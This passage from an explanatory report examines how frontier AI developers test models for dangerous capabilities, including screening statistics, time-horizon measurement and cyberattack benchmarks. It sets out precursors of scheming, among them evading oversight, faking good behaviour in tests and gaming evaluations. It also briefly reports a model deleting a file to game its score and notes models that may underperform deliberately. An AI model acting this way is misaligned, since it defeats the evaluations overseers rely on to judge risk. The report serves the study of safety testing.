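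Google DeepMind's framework relies on early-warning tests. The company sets an alert level below each critical capability level, so that a model should trigger an alert before it becomes dangerous. Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, reported in November 2026 that Google DeepMind uses both automated safety evaluations and manual red-teaming by specialist teams.

The EU's Code of Practice calls for lighter-touch evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points during a model's life, in addition to a full risk assessment before release. Companies can set the trigger points by time, training compute or stage of development, among other things. A framework published by METR (2025), organised around the Code's four risks, requires the developer to set specific trigger points for full evaluations as well as lighter ones. Setting these in advance makes it harder for the developer to see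 a worrying score and then decide that no further testing is necessary.

Under its 2024 policy, Anthropic tested models in two steps. It first did a preliminary assessment to establish whether a model was notably more capable than the last one to have had a comprehensive assessment. If the model had four times the effective compute, or six months' worth of further training and better elicitation, Anthropic had to do a new comprehensive assessment, in which it tried to show that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold. In February 2026, version 3 of the policy replaced this scheme with Risk Reports, in which Anthropic assesses the risks from its models, and Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which contain its plans for safety work. This change seems to put more weight on an overall argument about risk and less on whether a particular model has passed a fixed trigger.

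METR's template offers a cheaper scheme for developers whose models are well behind the frontier. Such a developer can rely on low-cost benchmarks as long as three conditions hold:

- Its models score below a chosen level on every general benchmark, such as tests of mathematics and programming.
- They score well below human experts and leading models on benchmarks for each dangerous capability.
- They have no special training on chemical or biological data.

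The developer fills in the template's limits. For example, on BioLP-bench, a test about biological laboratory protocols, experts averaged 38.4%, OpenAI's o1 scored 33% and its older GPT-4o scored 20%, so a developer might choose a limit of 15%. Under the template, developers also use scaling laws, which relate training compute to performance, to forecast when their models will pass these limits. This gives them time to prepare for more expensive tests.

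As soon as any condition fails, the developer must begin a full assessment. It looks for tasks that a model would have to be able to do to have the dangerous capability, then tries to show that its model can't do them even after serious elicitation, including training on harmful tasks. An internal committee and an outside organisation review the results. If the developer cannot confirm within four weeks of starting the assessment that its security matches the model's capabilities, it halts frontier development until it can.

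METR suggests the frontier of early 2024 as an example of a reference point. Models have improved so much since then that a developer still using it would probably have to fully assess most new general-purpose models, which would be safe but would make the quick screen pointless. A developer who kept raising the limits with the frontier could fail to fully assess dangerous models, because a model can be far behind the best ones and still be dangerous. The limits for each dangerous capability should be based on evidence about harm, and only the general limits can sensibly rise with the frontier. METR also warns that the template's full assessment may be inadequate for companies at the frontier.

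### Building a new suite of tests

All these schemes assume that suitable tests already exist, but for a new danger somebody has to build them. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) recommends starting with the decision that the tests will inform. Gekker, Segal and colleagues work at Pattern Labs, a company that builds security evaluations. They base their advice on experience and leave experimental checks of it to future work.

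In one example, an official must decide whether to allow the release of a model that might help software developers attack critical infrastructure. The official's concerns narrow the threat model to attacks in the coming year, in one jurisdiction, by insiders who already work at the facilities. Insiders can already program and know the site, so tests of general programming or outside reconnaissance would be of little use. They may not know how to move from one computer to others on the same network without losing control of the attack, so the team chooses to test the model for that ability.

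Next, before anyone has seen a result, the team sets a threshold. In the example, a model reaches it if its code spreads through the network and does damage in 10% of attempts. That figure determines how much testing the team needs. A model that succeeds exactly 10% of the time has a 35% chance of failing ten attempts in a row (0.9¹⁰), so ten failures would be weak evidence of safety. The team would need 29 failures in a row to bring this chance below 5%.

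Gekker and colleagues go from the threshold to individual tasks and then to the suite. It makes sense to try a handful of pilot tasks before building the full suite, because many of the faults they describe would be hard to foresee but fairly easy to spot in a trial run. In one case, evaluators scored a model on whether its output matched the contents of a file. The model deleted the file, produced no output and got a nearly perfect score. In another, a model was supposed to extract hidden text from a file. It wrote out a command and the expected output, including the correct answer, without running the command, evidently because the exercise had been in its training data. A team that reads the full record of a few attempts can catch such problems before writing a hundred similar tasks.

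Evaluators next collect human baselines, so that they can tell what a score means. The people who attempt the tasks should have the right expertise, enough time, a reason to try hard and, where a real attacker would have them, reference materials and internet access. If busy virologists answer unpaid and from memory, their average will be low and the model will look better than it is. Some evaluators also use human solve times, grading hacking exercises by how long the first human team took to solve them. This worked well for one set of tasks, but in some code-breaking exercises the team spends most of that time waiting for a computer to try every possible key, so the solve time is a poor measure of how difficult the problem was.

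Once the team has working tasks and baselines, it can build the full set of tasks. The set should cover different versions of the capability, such as several types of software flaw, because models often improve unevenly. Some tasks should be easier than the threshold, so that evaluators can see when a model is approaching it. Several should overlap, in case a capable model fails one by accident. The team also has to decide how to score partial success. A pass-or-fail test gives zero to a model that completes nine steps of an attack and fails the tenth. That may be appropriate if the concern is a model acting alone, but it would badly understate the danger if a human attacker could easily do the last step.

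### Parallel stages and release dates

The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that real assessments are often less orderly than its sequence. Evaluators may run different kinds of tests in parallel or return to an earlier stage. For instance, it can be worth running a human trial early to check whether the bottlenecks that experts have identified are real. Bottleneck assessments and threat simulations are also not always clearly distinct, since both can involve people attempting realistic tasks.

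If early results suggest little risk, a developer may let red-teamers or trusted partners use a model while continuing its own tests. This is fairly safe when the concern is misuse by people with few resources, but less so for dangers that can arise before release. The Forum suggests giving only essential staff access when a model shows a large jump in capability.

The main objection to testing in stages is that the slowest and most realistic test comes last, when the release date is closest. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that at least 20 business days is considered appropriate for most evaluations under the EU's Code, while outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had one week. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually cannot design new tests, adapt old ones or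 rerun those that failed, so they tend to find only the obvious problems. Even 20 business days would probably be too little time to recruit novices, train them in laboratory safety and run a trial like the one for Model B.

Developers face similar pressure in their own testing. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* cites 2025 reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, who led preparedness at the company, replied that automation had helped it strike "a good balance". His answer is fair for benchmarks, which software can run and grade, but less convincing for human trials, because automation does not make novices work faster in a laboratory.

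Developers have two better replies. The first is that they don't need the last stage before every release. A company that assumes the model is dangerous after a bottleneck assessment, and adds strong safeguards, can release it while testing continues. How well this works depends on the safeguards, and it does little for a company that has none ready. The second comes from the Frontier Model Forum, which suggests running threat simulations periodically on representative models and applying the findings to similar ones. This would take human trials out of the release schedule. But a developer may release a more capable model before a months-long trial ends, and would then have to guess how much the uplift has grown.

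Longer testing before release can cause a problem besides delay. Charnock and colleagues note that developers may keep changing a model during those 20 business days, so evaluators end up testing a different version from the one the public gets. To avoid this, some developers are exploring ways to assess a version from late in training and then use automated measures to check that later changes stay within set limits. The Forum does not yet consider these techniques reliable.

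## How much danger goes undetected under different orders of testing?

Running a quick screen before a full assessment, as most developers' staged schemes do, saves a lot of work but lets more dangerous models through. Suppose, using invented figures, that 5 of 100 models are over a capability threshold. The screen catches 90% of those 5 and falsely flags 20% of the other 95. The full assessment catches 95% of the dangerous models that reach it.

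On average the screen flags 4.5 dangerous models and 19 safe ones, so evaluators run 23.5 full assessments instead of 100. The screen misses 0.5 dangerous models, and the full assessment misses another 0.225, which is 5% of the 4.5 it covers. Together they miss 0.725 dangerous models, compared with 0.25 if every model had a full assessment. Evaluators therefore save about 160 full assessments for each extra dangerous model they miss.

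They could also lower the score at which the screen flags a model. Suppose it then catches 98% of the dangerous models but wrongly flags 40% of the safe ones.

| Procedure | Full assessments | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|
| Screen that catches 90% and falsely flags 20% | 23.5 | 0.725 |
| Screen that catches 98% and falsely flags 40% | 42.9 | 0.345 |
| Full assessment of every model | 100 | 0.25 |

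The more sensitive screen prevents one miss for every 51 extra assessments. Assessing every model prevents only one more miss for every 600 assessments beyond those. On these figures, evaluators with some time to spare would do better to make the screen more sensitive than to abandon it.

A clean result is also less reassuring when dangerous models are more common. If 5 in 100 models are dangerous, a model that passes the original screen has a 1 in 153 chance of being dangerous. If 20 in 100 are dangerous, the chance is 1 in 33. If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, evaluators should act on any chance above 1 in 100, so passing the screen is enough to clear a model in the first case but not in the second.

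### When both tests fail on the same models

So far we have assumed that the full assessment is just as likely to catch a dangerous model that the screen missed as one that the screen flagged. But both tests might miss the same dangerous models, for example because the evaluators used weak prompts both times or the models deliberately underperformed.

This can reduce the total number missed. If the full assessment still catches 95% of all dangerous models, and its failures are all models that the screen has already missed, then it catches every dangerous model that the screen passes on to it, and the total missed falls from 0.725 to 0.5.

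Tests that fail on the same models become a problem when evaluators use one to check the other. Suppose evaluators fully assess every model that the screen cleared. They find 95% of the dangerous models among them if the two tests fail independently, but only half if the tests fail on the same models.

A developer could also overestimate its full assessment, because it mostly sees how the assessment performs on models that the screen has flagged. If the assessment catches 95% of the dangerous models that the screen flags but none that the screen misses, assessing all 100 models would miss 0.725 dangerous ones, the same number as the two-stage procedure. To benefit from a second test, evaluators need one that could detect dangerous models the screen misses, such as a long practical task after a set of written questions.

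### A model of detection along a scale of danger

The two-stage calculation counts a model as either over the threshold or under it, but a model barely over the threshold is harder to catch than one far over it. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) offers a way to calculate the difference. It places all dangers on a single scale of severity, *y*, and assumes that each test checks for danger at some point on that scale. The evaluators' estimate, ŷ, is the highest level of danger that any test detects. The estimate is a lower bound, because the model may be more dangerous than the tests show.

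The quality of the tests at each level is the test sensitivity, *r(y)*. This is a rate of detection per unit of severity. If *r* is 2, the tests covering a thin slice of the scale, 0.01 units wide, have about a 2% chance of detecting a model that has reached that slice. The probability that the tests detect nothing above a level ŷ is then

F(ŷ) = exp(−∫ r(u) du),

where the integral runs from ŷ up to the model's true level. To use the formula, evaluators add up the sensitivity of all the tests between those two levels. The larger the total, the less likely it is that every one of those tests fails to detect the danger, and the chance falls exponentially.

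Suppose *r* = 2 throughout and a model is 0.25 units over the threshold. If that distance is divided into 25 thin slices, the evaluators have a 98% chance of detecting nothing in each slice, so they miss the model in all 25 about 60% of the time. The formula gives the exact chance of detection as 1 − exp(−0.5), or 39%. For a model one unit over the threshold, it is 1 − exp(−2), or 86%.

These tests also underestimate danger by half a unit on average, once the model is some way up the scale. In general the average error is 1/*r*. (Bova and colleagues call this bias positive, but it is negative under their formula, which subtracts the true level from the average estimate.)

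If evaluators run every test, the order does not affect the final estimate in this model. Order matters when they run out of time or are deciding which tests to build first. Say they have time to cover only one unit of the scale, and the AI model is one unit over the threshold. They have an 86% chance of detecting the crossing if they choose the tests just above the threshold, but no chance if they choose the tests just below it.

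Bova and colleagues compare two test suites, one four times as sensitive as the other, on a danger scale from 0 to 10 with a threshold at 5. When danger rises by one unit per time step, the more sensitive suite takes an average of 0.5 steps to detect that the threshold has been crossed, and the less sensitive one takes 1.5. The less sensitive suite still detects the crossing eventually more than 90% of the time, because it keeps testing at every level.

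They then cut the sensitivity of both suites to 0.1 above level 6, as might happen if nobody had the resources to build tests for more severe dangers. The better suite misses the crossing altogether about 10% of the time, and the weaker one 40%. If the threshold is above level 6, both suites miss it more than 80% of the time. Good tests for less severe dangers cannot make up for this, since only a test at or above the threshold can show that a model has crossed it.

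### Removing the tests around the threshold

Now suppose that evaluators keep *r* = 2 everywhere except within half a unit of the threshold on either side, where they have no tests. This could easily happen if the tests near the threshold took longest or were hardest to run safely.

A model 0.25 units over the threshold now has no chance of being caught, rather than 39%. At one unit over, the chance is 63% instead of 86%, and it doesn't reach 86% until 1.5 units. The average delay doubles from half a unit to a full unit, so if danger rose by one unit a year, evaluators would learn of the crossing after twelve months on average instead of six.

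The missing tests below the threshold do not add to this delay, but they leave evaluators without warning. As the model's danger rises through the gap, the highest danger that evaluators can detect stays the same. By the time the model leaves the gap, they underestimate its danger by 1.5 units on average, three times the usual error. In the results, danger would appear to level off just as the model crossed the threshold.

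### Dividing effort between near and severe dangers

Bova and colleagues also simulate how evaluators might build a test suite over time with limited resources. They compare building it to track how dangerous current models are with building it to detect when a model crosses a distant threshold.

If evaluators build tests only for dangers close to the current frontier, they underestimate danger by more and more over time, because they place new tests based on their latest estimate, which is already too low. A sudden rise in danger could far exceed the highest level their tests cover. If they build tests only around the threshold, they cannot see models approaching it. They may then cut spending on tests because nothing seems to be happening, or find too late that they set the threshold too high and that models could already do harm below it.

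In a small example of the trade-off, evaluators know that today's best model is at level 3 and the threshold is at level 5. They can run tests with a total sensitivity of 4, spread as they like between levels 3 and 7.

| Where the tests go | Average underestimate when a model reaches the threshold | Chance of detecting a model one unit over it |
|---|---|---|
| Levels 3 to 5 | 0.5 units | 0% |
| Levels 5 to 7 | 2 units | 86% |
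| Evenly from 3 to 7 | 0.9 units | 63% |

The even spread avoids the worst result on both measures, though it is not the best on either. Bova and colleagues recommend a similar balance between tests of more severe dangers and tests near the current estimated frontier. Their advice makes most sense when nobody knows how fast danger is rising. With an accurate forecast, evaluators could do all their testing at and just below the level they expected next.

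In another simulation, competition between developers makes spending on new tests fall rapidly. The tests already built keep working for a while, and the error shrinks at first. Once models pass the last of the well-funded tests, the error jumps just beyond the threshold, and evaluators have very little chance of detecting that a model has crossed it. The early accuracy is dangerous because it could persuade people that they understand the risk.

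Starting late also makes testing harder, since evaluators have to do the same work in less time and with less information about the trend. If tests show slow growth in danger and no incidents, Bova and colleagues suggest building new tests at or near the threshold anyway. They would have evaluators write down in advance what results to expect if their current estimates are right and if those estimates are too low. If past estimates have repeatedly been too low and the threshold is close, a government could consider requiring developers to scale up their models in smaller steps.

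### False alarms and unknown sensitivity

The mathematical model assumes that tests never give false alarms, so a test for a danger that the AI model doesn't have always comes back negative. Real tests are less reliable, as when an AI model received a nearly perfect score for deleting a file. A single false alarm can ruin an estimate based on the highest danger detected. If evaluators run 20 independent tests for dangers above an AI model's true level, and each has a 2% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 33%. With 100 such tests, it is 87%.

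Evaluators can reduce this problem by examining each alarm before accepting it, but they then risk what Bova and colleagues call motivated reasoning. A team nearing a deadline may dismiss a real warning as a false alarm and spend its remaining time justifying the dismissal.

The formula also treats misses at different levels as independent, the same assumption that caused problems in two-stage screening. Suppose that in one evaluation out of five, the evaluators prompt the model so badly that every test misses the danger. The chance of detecting a model one unit over the threshold then drops from 86% to 69%. That chance never rises above 80%, however far the model is over the threshold.

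A more basic difficulty is that nobody knows *r* for a real suite. Bova and colleagues considered Apollo Research's tests for scheming (pursuing a hidden goal through deception), which reported the percentage of responses in which models schemed, and METR's tests of software work, which reported how often models passed its tasks. These figures aren't enough to calculate *r*, which requires knowing how often the tests detect a capability in models already known to have it. There are few models whose capabilities anyone knows independently of the tests. The mathematical model is therefore useful for comparing ways to build a suite, but it can't yet be used to calculate the false-negative rate of an actual one.

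### Can one scale measure danger?

The closest real counterpart to the single scale is METR's time horizon, which ranks tasks by how long they take a skilled person. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, then fits a curve to each AI model's successes and failures. A simple way to write the curve is

P = 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where *t* is the human time for a task, *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model would succeed half the time.

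Task length predicts success only roughly. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Evaluators with only one task of that length could easily have judged GPT-5 much more or much less capable than it was.

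The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Tests spaced evenly on this scale would give warnings at uneven intervals.

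Performance varies even more between kinds of work. METR (2026) reports that horizons for mathematics are fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter. A model with a two-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of about one to three minutes in using a computer by sight. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and at 35% of those that would take four to eight. The gap between types of work was much wider, with 79% success at monitoring training runs and 25% at writing code for running finished models. Some of that gap may be due to task length, but a single number for "research ability" would hide most of it.

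Bova and colleagues face the same problem because their model measures danger on a single scale. They suggest extending it to several scales, because the greatest risks probably come from combinations of capabilities. An AI model might be excellent at finding software flaws but poor at staying hidden in a network. Whether it is dangerous depends on whether the attacker needs help with both.

Their model also assumes that more dangerous capabilities are harder for AI to acquire. This is reasonable within one threat model, where completing a whole attack is both harder and more dangerous than its first step. It is less reasonable across threat models, since imitating a relative's voice to defraud somebody is much easier than proving a difficult theorem and does more harm. Evaluators who delay testing for severe dangers because they expect those capabilities to arrive last could therefore be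 too late for the ones that turn out to be easy.

A benchmark scale may also carry over poorly to real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that models reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google, while estimates extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long. His OpenAI figure includes his own correction for faulty tasks and tools. Part of the gap arises because employees who know a project work faster than METR's contractors, who are new to each task. An attacker breaking into an unfamiliar network may be more like the contractors, so the gap is weaker evidence about hacking than about office work.

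### When the scale runs out

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. But in May, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks took 16 hours or longer.

Five tasks are too few to measure a strong model's success rate precisely. A model that would succeed at 55% of all such tasks still has a 5% chance of solving all five, so a perfect score hardly distinguishes it from one that would succeed at nearly all of them. METR also needs tasks long enough for the model to fail often, so that its fitted curve can locate the model's horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. Without them, the data give a lower limit on the horizon but almost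 no upper limit. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the interval for Claude Opus 4.6, a slightly earlier model, as 5 to 66 hours.

Testing can also make the strongest models look more capable than they are. METR (2026) explains that uncertainty about how long tasks take people tends to push up these models' 50% horizons. Correcting for it might lower the horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. This also differs from Bova and colleagues' model, in which tests can only underestimate capability.

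The growth rate seems more reliable than the time horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For a capability threshold, the horizon itself matters more than the growth rate, so an evaluator may know fairly well how fast models are improving and still not know whether a particular model has crossed it.

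Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that the suite has run out of hard enough tasks only at a 50% success rate, and still has plenty of room at 80% and more at 95%. He is right if the question is whether a company can rely on a model to do a job. But an attacker who can try again may accept a 10% success rate, and the suite ran out at that rate even earlier than at 50%. Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of about 4 hours at 80% success and at least 16 hours at 50%. If the 50% horizon were exactly 16 hours and the same curve continued, its 10% horizon would be about 144 hours, or more than three working weeks.

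METR extended the scale in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing reporting by The Information, says that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons would have more than tripled between the warning in May and the update in November.

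Longer tasks are slow and expensive to build. If three professionals each attempt a 40-hour task, METR pays for 120 hours of work to get one point on the scale, and some of them may fail. The update also includes open-ended tasks that software cannot easily grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. That task cannot yet distinguish between models, but it leaves room to measure later ones, which is a good reason to build some tests well before any model can pass them.

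## Can a dangerous capability be split into parts and tested part by part?

Long, realistic tests are expensive to build, so evaluators often test the smaller abilities that a dangerous capability requires. As in a bottleneck assessment, a model that lacks any one of these abilities lacks the dangerous capability. For example, an attacker might need to find a software flaw and then write a program that exploits it. A model that finds the flaw in 80% of attempts but writes the program in only 5% will manage both in at most 5% of attempts.

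If evaluators stop at the first clear failure, they should start with the test that takes the least time relative to the chance that the model fails it. Suppose half of all models fail a one-day test, 90% fail a three-day test, and the two results are independent. Testing takes 2.5 days on average if evaluators start with the one-day test and 3.1 days if they start with the three-day test, even though more models fail the three-day test.

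Testing the parts can rule out a dangerous capability but can't confirm it, because a model may have every part and still be unable to put them together. A missing part rules out the capability only if that part is necessary, which is often hard to establish.

### Precursory capabilities and zones

*Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) calls these smaller abilities precursory capabilities and defines them as "but for" skills, meaning that a certain action is impossible without them. The idea comes from event trees, which nuclear engineers use to trace how an accident could develop step by step. In the paper's simplest example, a thief who wants to empty a vault needs to be able to pick locks, which requires skill with tools, good hand-eye coordination and knowledge of how locks work. The thief also needs more basic abilities, such as seeing or feeling the vault and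 holding the tools.

Pistillo and Stix arrange precursory capabilities in zones, according to how close each one is to the dangerous capability. They illustrate this with scheming. Starting from the most basic abilities, a model can:

- reason about itself and achieve goals;
- reason that oversight may exist and that others can affect it;
- reason that its goals differ from other people's, and about pursuing them covertly;
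- reason that it is less likely to succeed if anyone discovers its goals, and that it needs to evade or undermine oversight;
- achieve goals covertly, lie about its abilities and fake good behaviour in tests;
- do all this under strong oversight, and finally game evaluations without anyone noticing.

The later abilities depend on the earlier ones. For instance, a model can't reason about the need to undermine oversight if it can't reason that others can affect it.

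Developers already had partial lists of this kind. In 2024 Anthropic listed eight simpler abilities that would come before dangerous autonomy, OpenAI listed seven and Google DeepMind two. All three included acquiring resources, but only Anthropic included deceiving people. Pistillo and Stix wanted developers to agree on one list for each danger, and to tell government institutes such as AISI as soon as a test revealed a precursory capability, instead of waiting until release. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025), a summary of this work, also suggests using these abilities as finer triggers for the commitments in companies' safety frameworks.

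How much of a warning a precursory capability gives depends on how common it is. If every model with the dangerous capability D must also have the smaller ability A, then

P(D given A) = P(D)/P(A).

Suppose 5% of models have the dangerous capability. If 90% have the smaller ability, finding it in a model raises the chance that the model has the dangerous capability only from 5% to 5.6%. If only 10% have it, the chance rises to 50%. The abilities closest to the dangerous capability therefore give the clearest warnings, but they probably leave the least time to respond.

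Pistillo and Stix present the scheming example as an illustration and expect a full version to be a network of connected abilities. Some links in the example are doubtful. A model might learn to hide its mistakes because training happened to reward hiding them, without reasoning about the consequences of being caught. Evaluators who waited for signs of that reasoning would miss the concealment.

### When a missing part does not make a model safe

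Experts may think a part is necessary when it isn't. The Frontier Model Forum's example is coming up with ideas for new biological threats, which experts widely regard as a bottleneck. A model that is bad at this could still help an attacker in ways nobody has tested, such as solving practical problems with a known pathogen.

A person may also supply the part that the model lacks. In Gekker and colleagues' example, the insiders already work at the facilities they attack. A model that is safe under one threat model may therefore be dangerous under another.

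Another AI model could also fill the gap. The Forum describes two models, one good at generating ideas and the other at carrying them out. As an invented example, suppose each model succeeds 90% of the time at its strong task and 10% at its weak one, and the results are independent. Either model alone would complete both tasks 9% of the time, but an attacker who used each model for its strong task would succeed 81% of the time. A developer testing only its own model would miss this. New tools create a similar problem, because a model that fails with the tools available today may pass with better ones next year.

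Finally, an attacker may find a different route. The thief who cannot pick a lock could bribe a guard to open the vault, in which case lock-picking was never a "but for" skill. An ability is necessary only if every workable route requires it. If one route requires abilities A and B and another requires A and C, only A is necessary, because a model without B could still use the second route. Evaluators can check the routes they know about, but they cannot be sure they know them all, particularly when the model may be better than they are at finding new ones.

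### Why scores on the parts do not give a score for the whole

If an attack has 32 steps and a model has an independent 95% chance of completing each one, its chance of completing all of them is 0.95³², or 19%. If its chance on each step rises to 99%, its chance of completing all 32 rises to 72%. The gain of four percentage points per step makes the model almost four times as likely to complete the whole attack, but evaluators could easily dismiss that gain as small.

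This calculation is useful for seeing how errors build up, but real steps are rarely independent. The results under other assumptions are very different.

| Assumption | 95% on each step | 99% on each step |
|---|---|---|
| Steps are independent, with one try at each | 19% | 72% |
| Failures on different steps all happen in the same attempts | 95% | 99% |
| Failures happen in different attempts as far as possible | 0% | 68% |
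| Steps are independent, with a second try after a failure | 92% | 99.7% |

Knowing only that a model succeeds at each step 95% of the time, an evaluator can't rule out any success rate for the whole from 0 to 95%. The exact formula is

P(whole) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 after step 1) × … × P(step 32 after the first 31).

Each figure after the first is the chance that the model completes a step, given that it has completed all the earlier ones. A test of an isolated step measures the chance of success from a starting point that the evaluators set up. In a real attempt, the model may have gathered useful information about the target in earlier steps, which makes the step easier. It may also have made a mistake it hasn't noticed, or lost track of what it was doing.

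Retries can matter even more than reliability. A model with an 80% chance of success at each of 32 independent steps has less than a 0.1% chance of completing them all without retrying any. With up to three tries at each step, it has a 77% chance. But retries help only if the model detects its failure and can continue. If each failed try carries a 10% risk that defenders detect the attack and end it, the chance falls to 38%. A test without defenders can therefore greatly overstate what a model that often fails but keeps trying could do.

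An average score also hides whether a model can complete the whole attack on its own, which is what evaluators most need to know. A model that always succeeds at 31 of 32 steps and always fails the last one averages 97%, but it can't complete the attack alone, however many times it retries.

### Google DeepMind's attack chain

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) splits attacks up in a way that depends less on finding strictly necessary parts. The researchers, from Google DeepMind, used a standard division of a cyberattack into seven stages, from gathering information about the target to achieving the attacker's final aim. They examined more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven common types of attack, such as phishing, malware and denial of service. To find the bottlenecks, they used detailed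 records of past attacks and asked experts to estimate how much each stage had cost the attackers.

Their main concern is how much a model could reduce those costs. Human attackers can already complete every stage if they have enough time, money and skill, so a model could increase the danger without doing any stage better than they can. The costs of the stages also add up to the cost of the whole attack, which isn't true of success rates. In an invented example, an attack costs $100,000, including $70,000 to find an unknown flaw and $10,000 to study the target. A model that cuts the cost of finding the flaw by 90% reduces the total to $37,000, while the same percentage cut in the cost of studying the target reduces it only to $91,000.

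Rodriguez and colleagues then tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished hacking challenges chosen to cover the bottlenecks. The model could issue up to 30 commands in each. It solved 11 challenges: both of the simplest ones, 4 of the 8 easy ones, 4 of the 28 medium ones and 1 of the 12 hard ones. Its success rate was 40% at avoiding detection and similar skills, 30% at developing malware, 11% at gathering information and 6% at exploiting flaws. With only 50 challenges, these rates are rough.

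The model often made simple errors in its commands, which were especially damaging in tasks with many steps. It also tended to fall back on generic strategies or keep trying small variations of something that had failed. Because its failures were related, retries would have helped it less than they would have if each try were independent. The researchers judged that the model could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities, and that current AI mainly helped them work faster and at larger scale.

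Models have since improved so much that these scores are mostly of historical interest. The method still seems useful, particularly because it led the researchers to test skills such as avoiding detection, which they thought other evaluators often overlooked. Its weak point is the last step, in which somebody has to estimate how much a model would reduce an attacker's costs. Solving 40% of a set of puzzles about avoiding detection does not translate directly into a percentage saving.

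### Isolated puzzles and whole attacks

AISI has tested the same models on isolated puzzles and on whole attacks. To test whole attacks, it built The Last Ones, a simulated company network in which an attack takes 32 steps, from looking around to taking over the whole network. The model starts with access to the network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the attack.

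AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026, Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

Judging by the averages, the steps were probably not equally difficult. Mythos Preview completed roughly 220 steps in total. Its three complete attempts account for 96 of them, so its seven failed attempts reached about 18 steps on average. If every step had been equally hard and the model had still finished 30% of its attempts, the failed ones would have averaged about 12. The model apparently got through the early steps fairly reliably and then met harder ones. Seven attempts are too few to be sure of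 this, but they give little support to a calculation that assumes the same reliability at every step.

In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). Both models had success rates near 100% on the longest tasks in AISI's set of isolated tests, so those tests had become too easy to show what remained difficult about a whole attack. The comparison between the two models, or between the two versions of Mythos Preview, is much less certain, because the true rate could be from about 7% to 65% with 3 successes in 10, and from 26% to 88% with 6 in 10.

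The newer Mythos Preview also finished Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so. Cooling Tower has only 7 steps, yet the model finished it less often than The Last Ones, which has 32. Its success rates correspond to an average reliability of about 84% per step in Cooling Tower and 98% in The Last Ones. The number of steps is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, because it depends heavily on how much work the designers included in each step.

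Cooling Tower also shows how failing one part of a test can hide ability at another. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the sections on ordinary office computers. AISI noted that the model might still be good at attacking industrial systems, because it never reached the sections that tested this.

Irregular, a company that tests models for hacking ability, found a similar gap between parts and wholes. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

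| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated tasks: attacks on simulated networks | 94% | 100% |
| Isolated tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Isolated tasks: avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |
| Whole attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |

Success on whole scenarios more than doubled, although no score on isolated tasks rose by more than 15 points. This is roughly what one would expect when success depends on a long chain of steps. In a chain of 32 independent steps, raising the reliability of each step from 96% to 98.4% would raise the success rate of the whole chain from 27% to 59%. Irregular's scenarios may be longer or shorter than that, so this example shows only how small the improvement in each step could have been.

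Astra also did better on the whole scenarios than on the isolated tests of avoiding detection, where it scored 52%. If every scenario had included a task as hard as those in the tests, with only one try, its success rate could not have been above 52%. The scenarios must have required easier forms of the skill, allowed retries or sometimes not required it at all. Using the test score as an upper limit, because avoiding detection seemed to be a bottleneck, would have underestimated how well Astra did on the scenarios.

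### Milestones and partial credit

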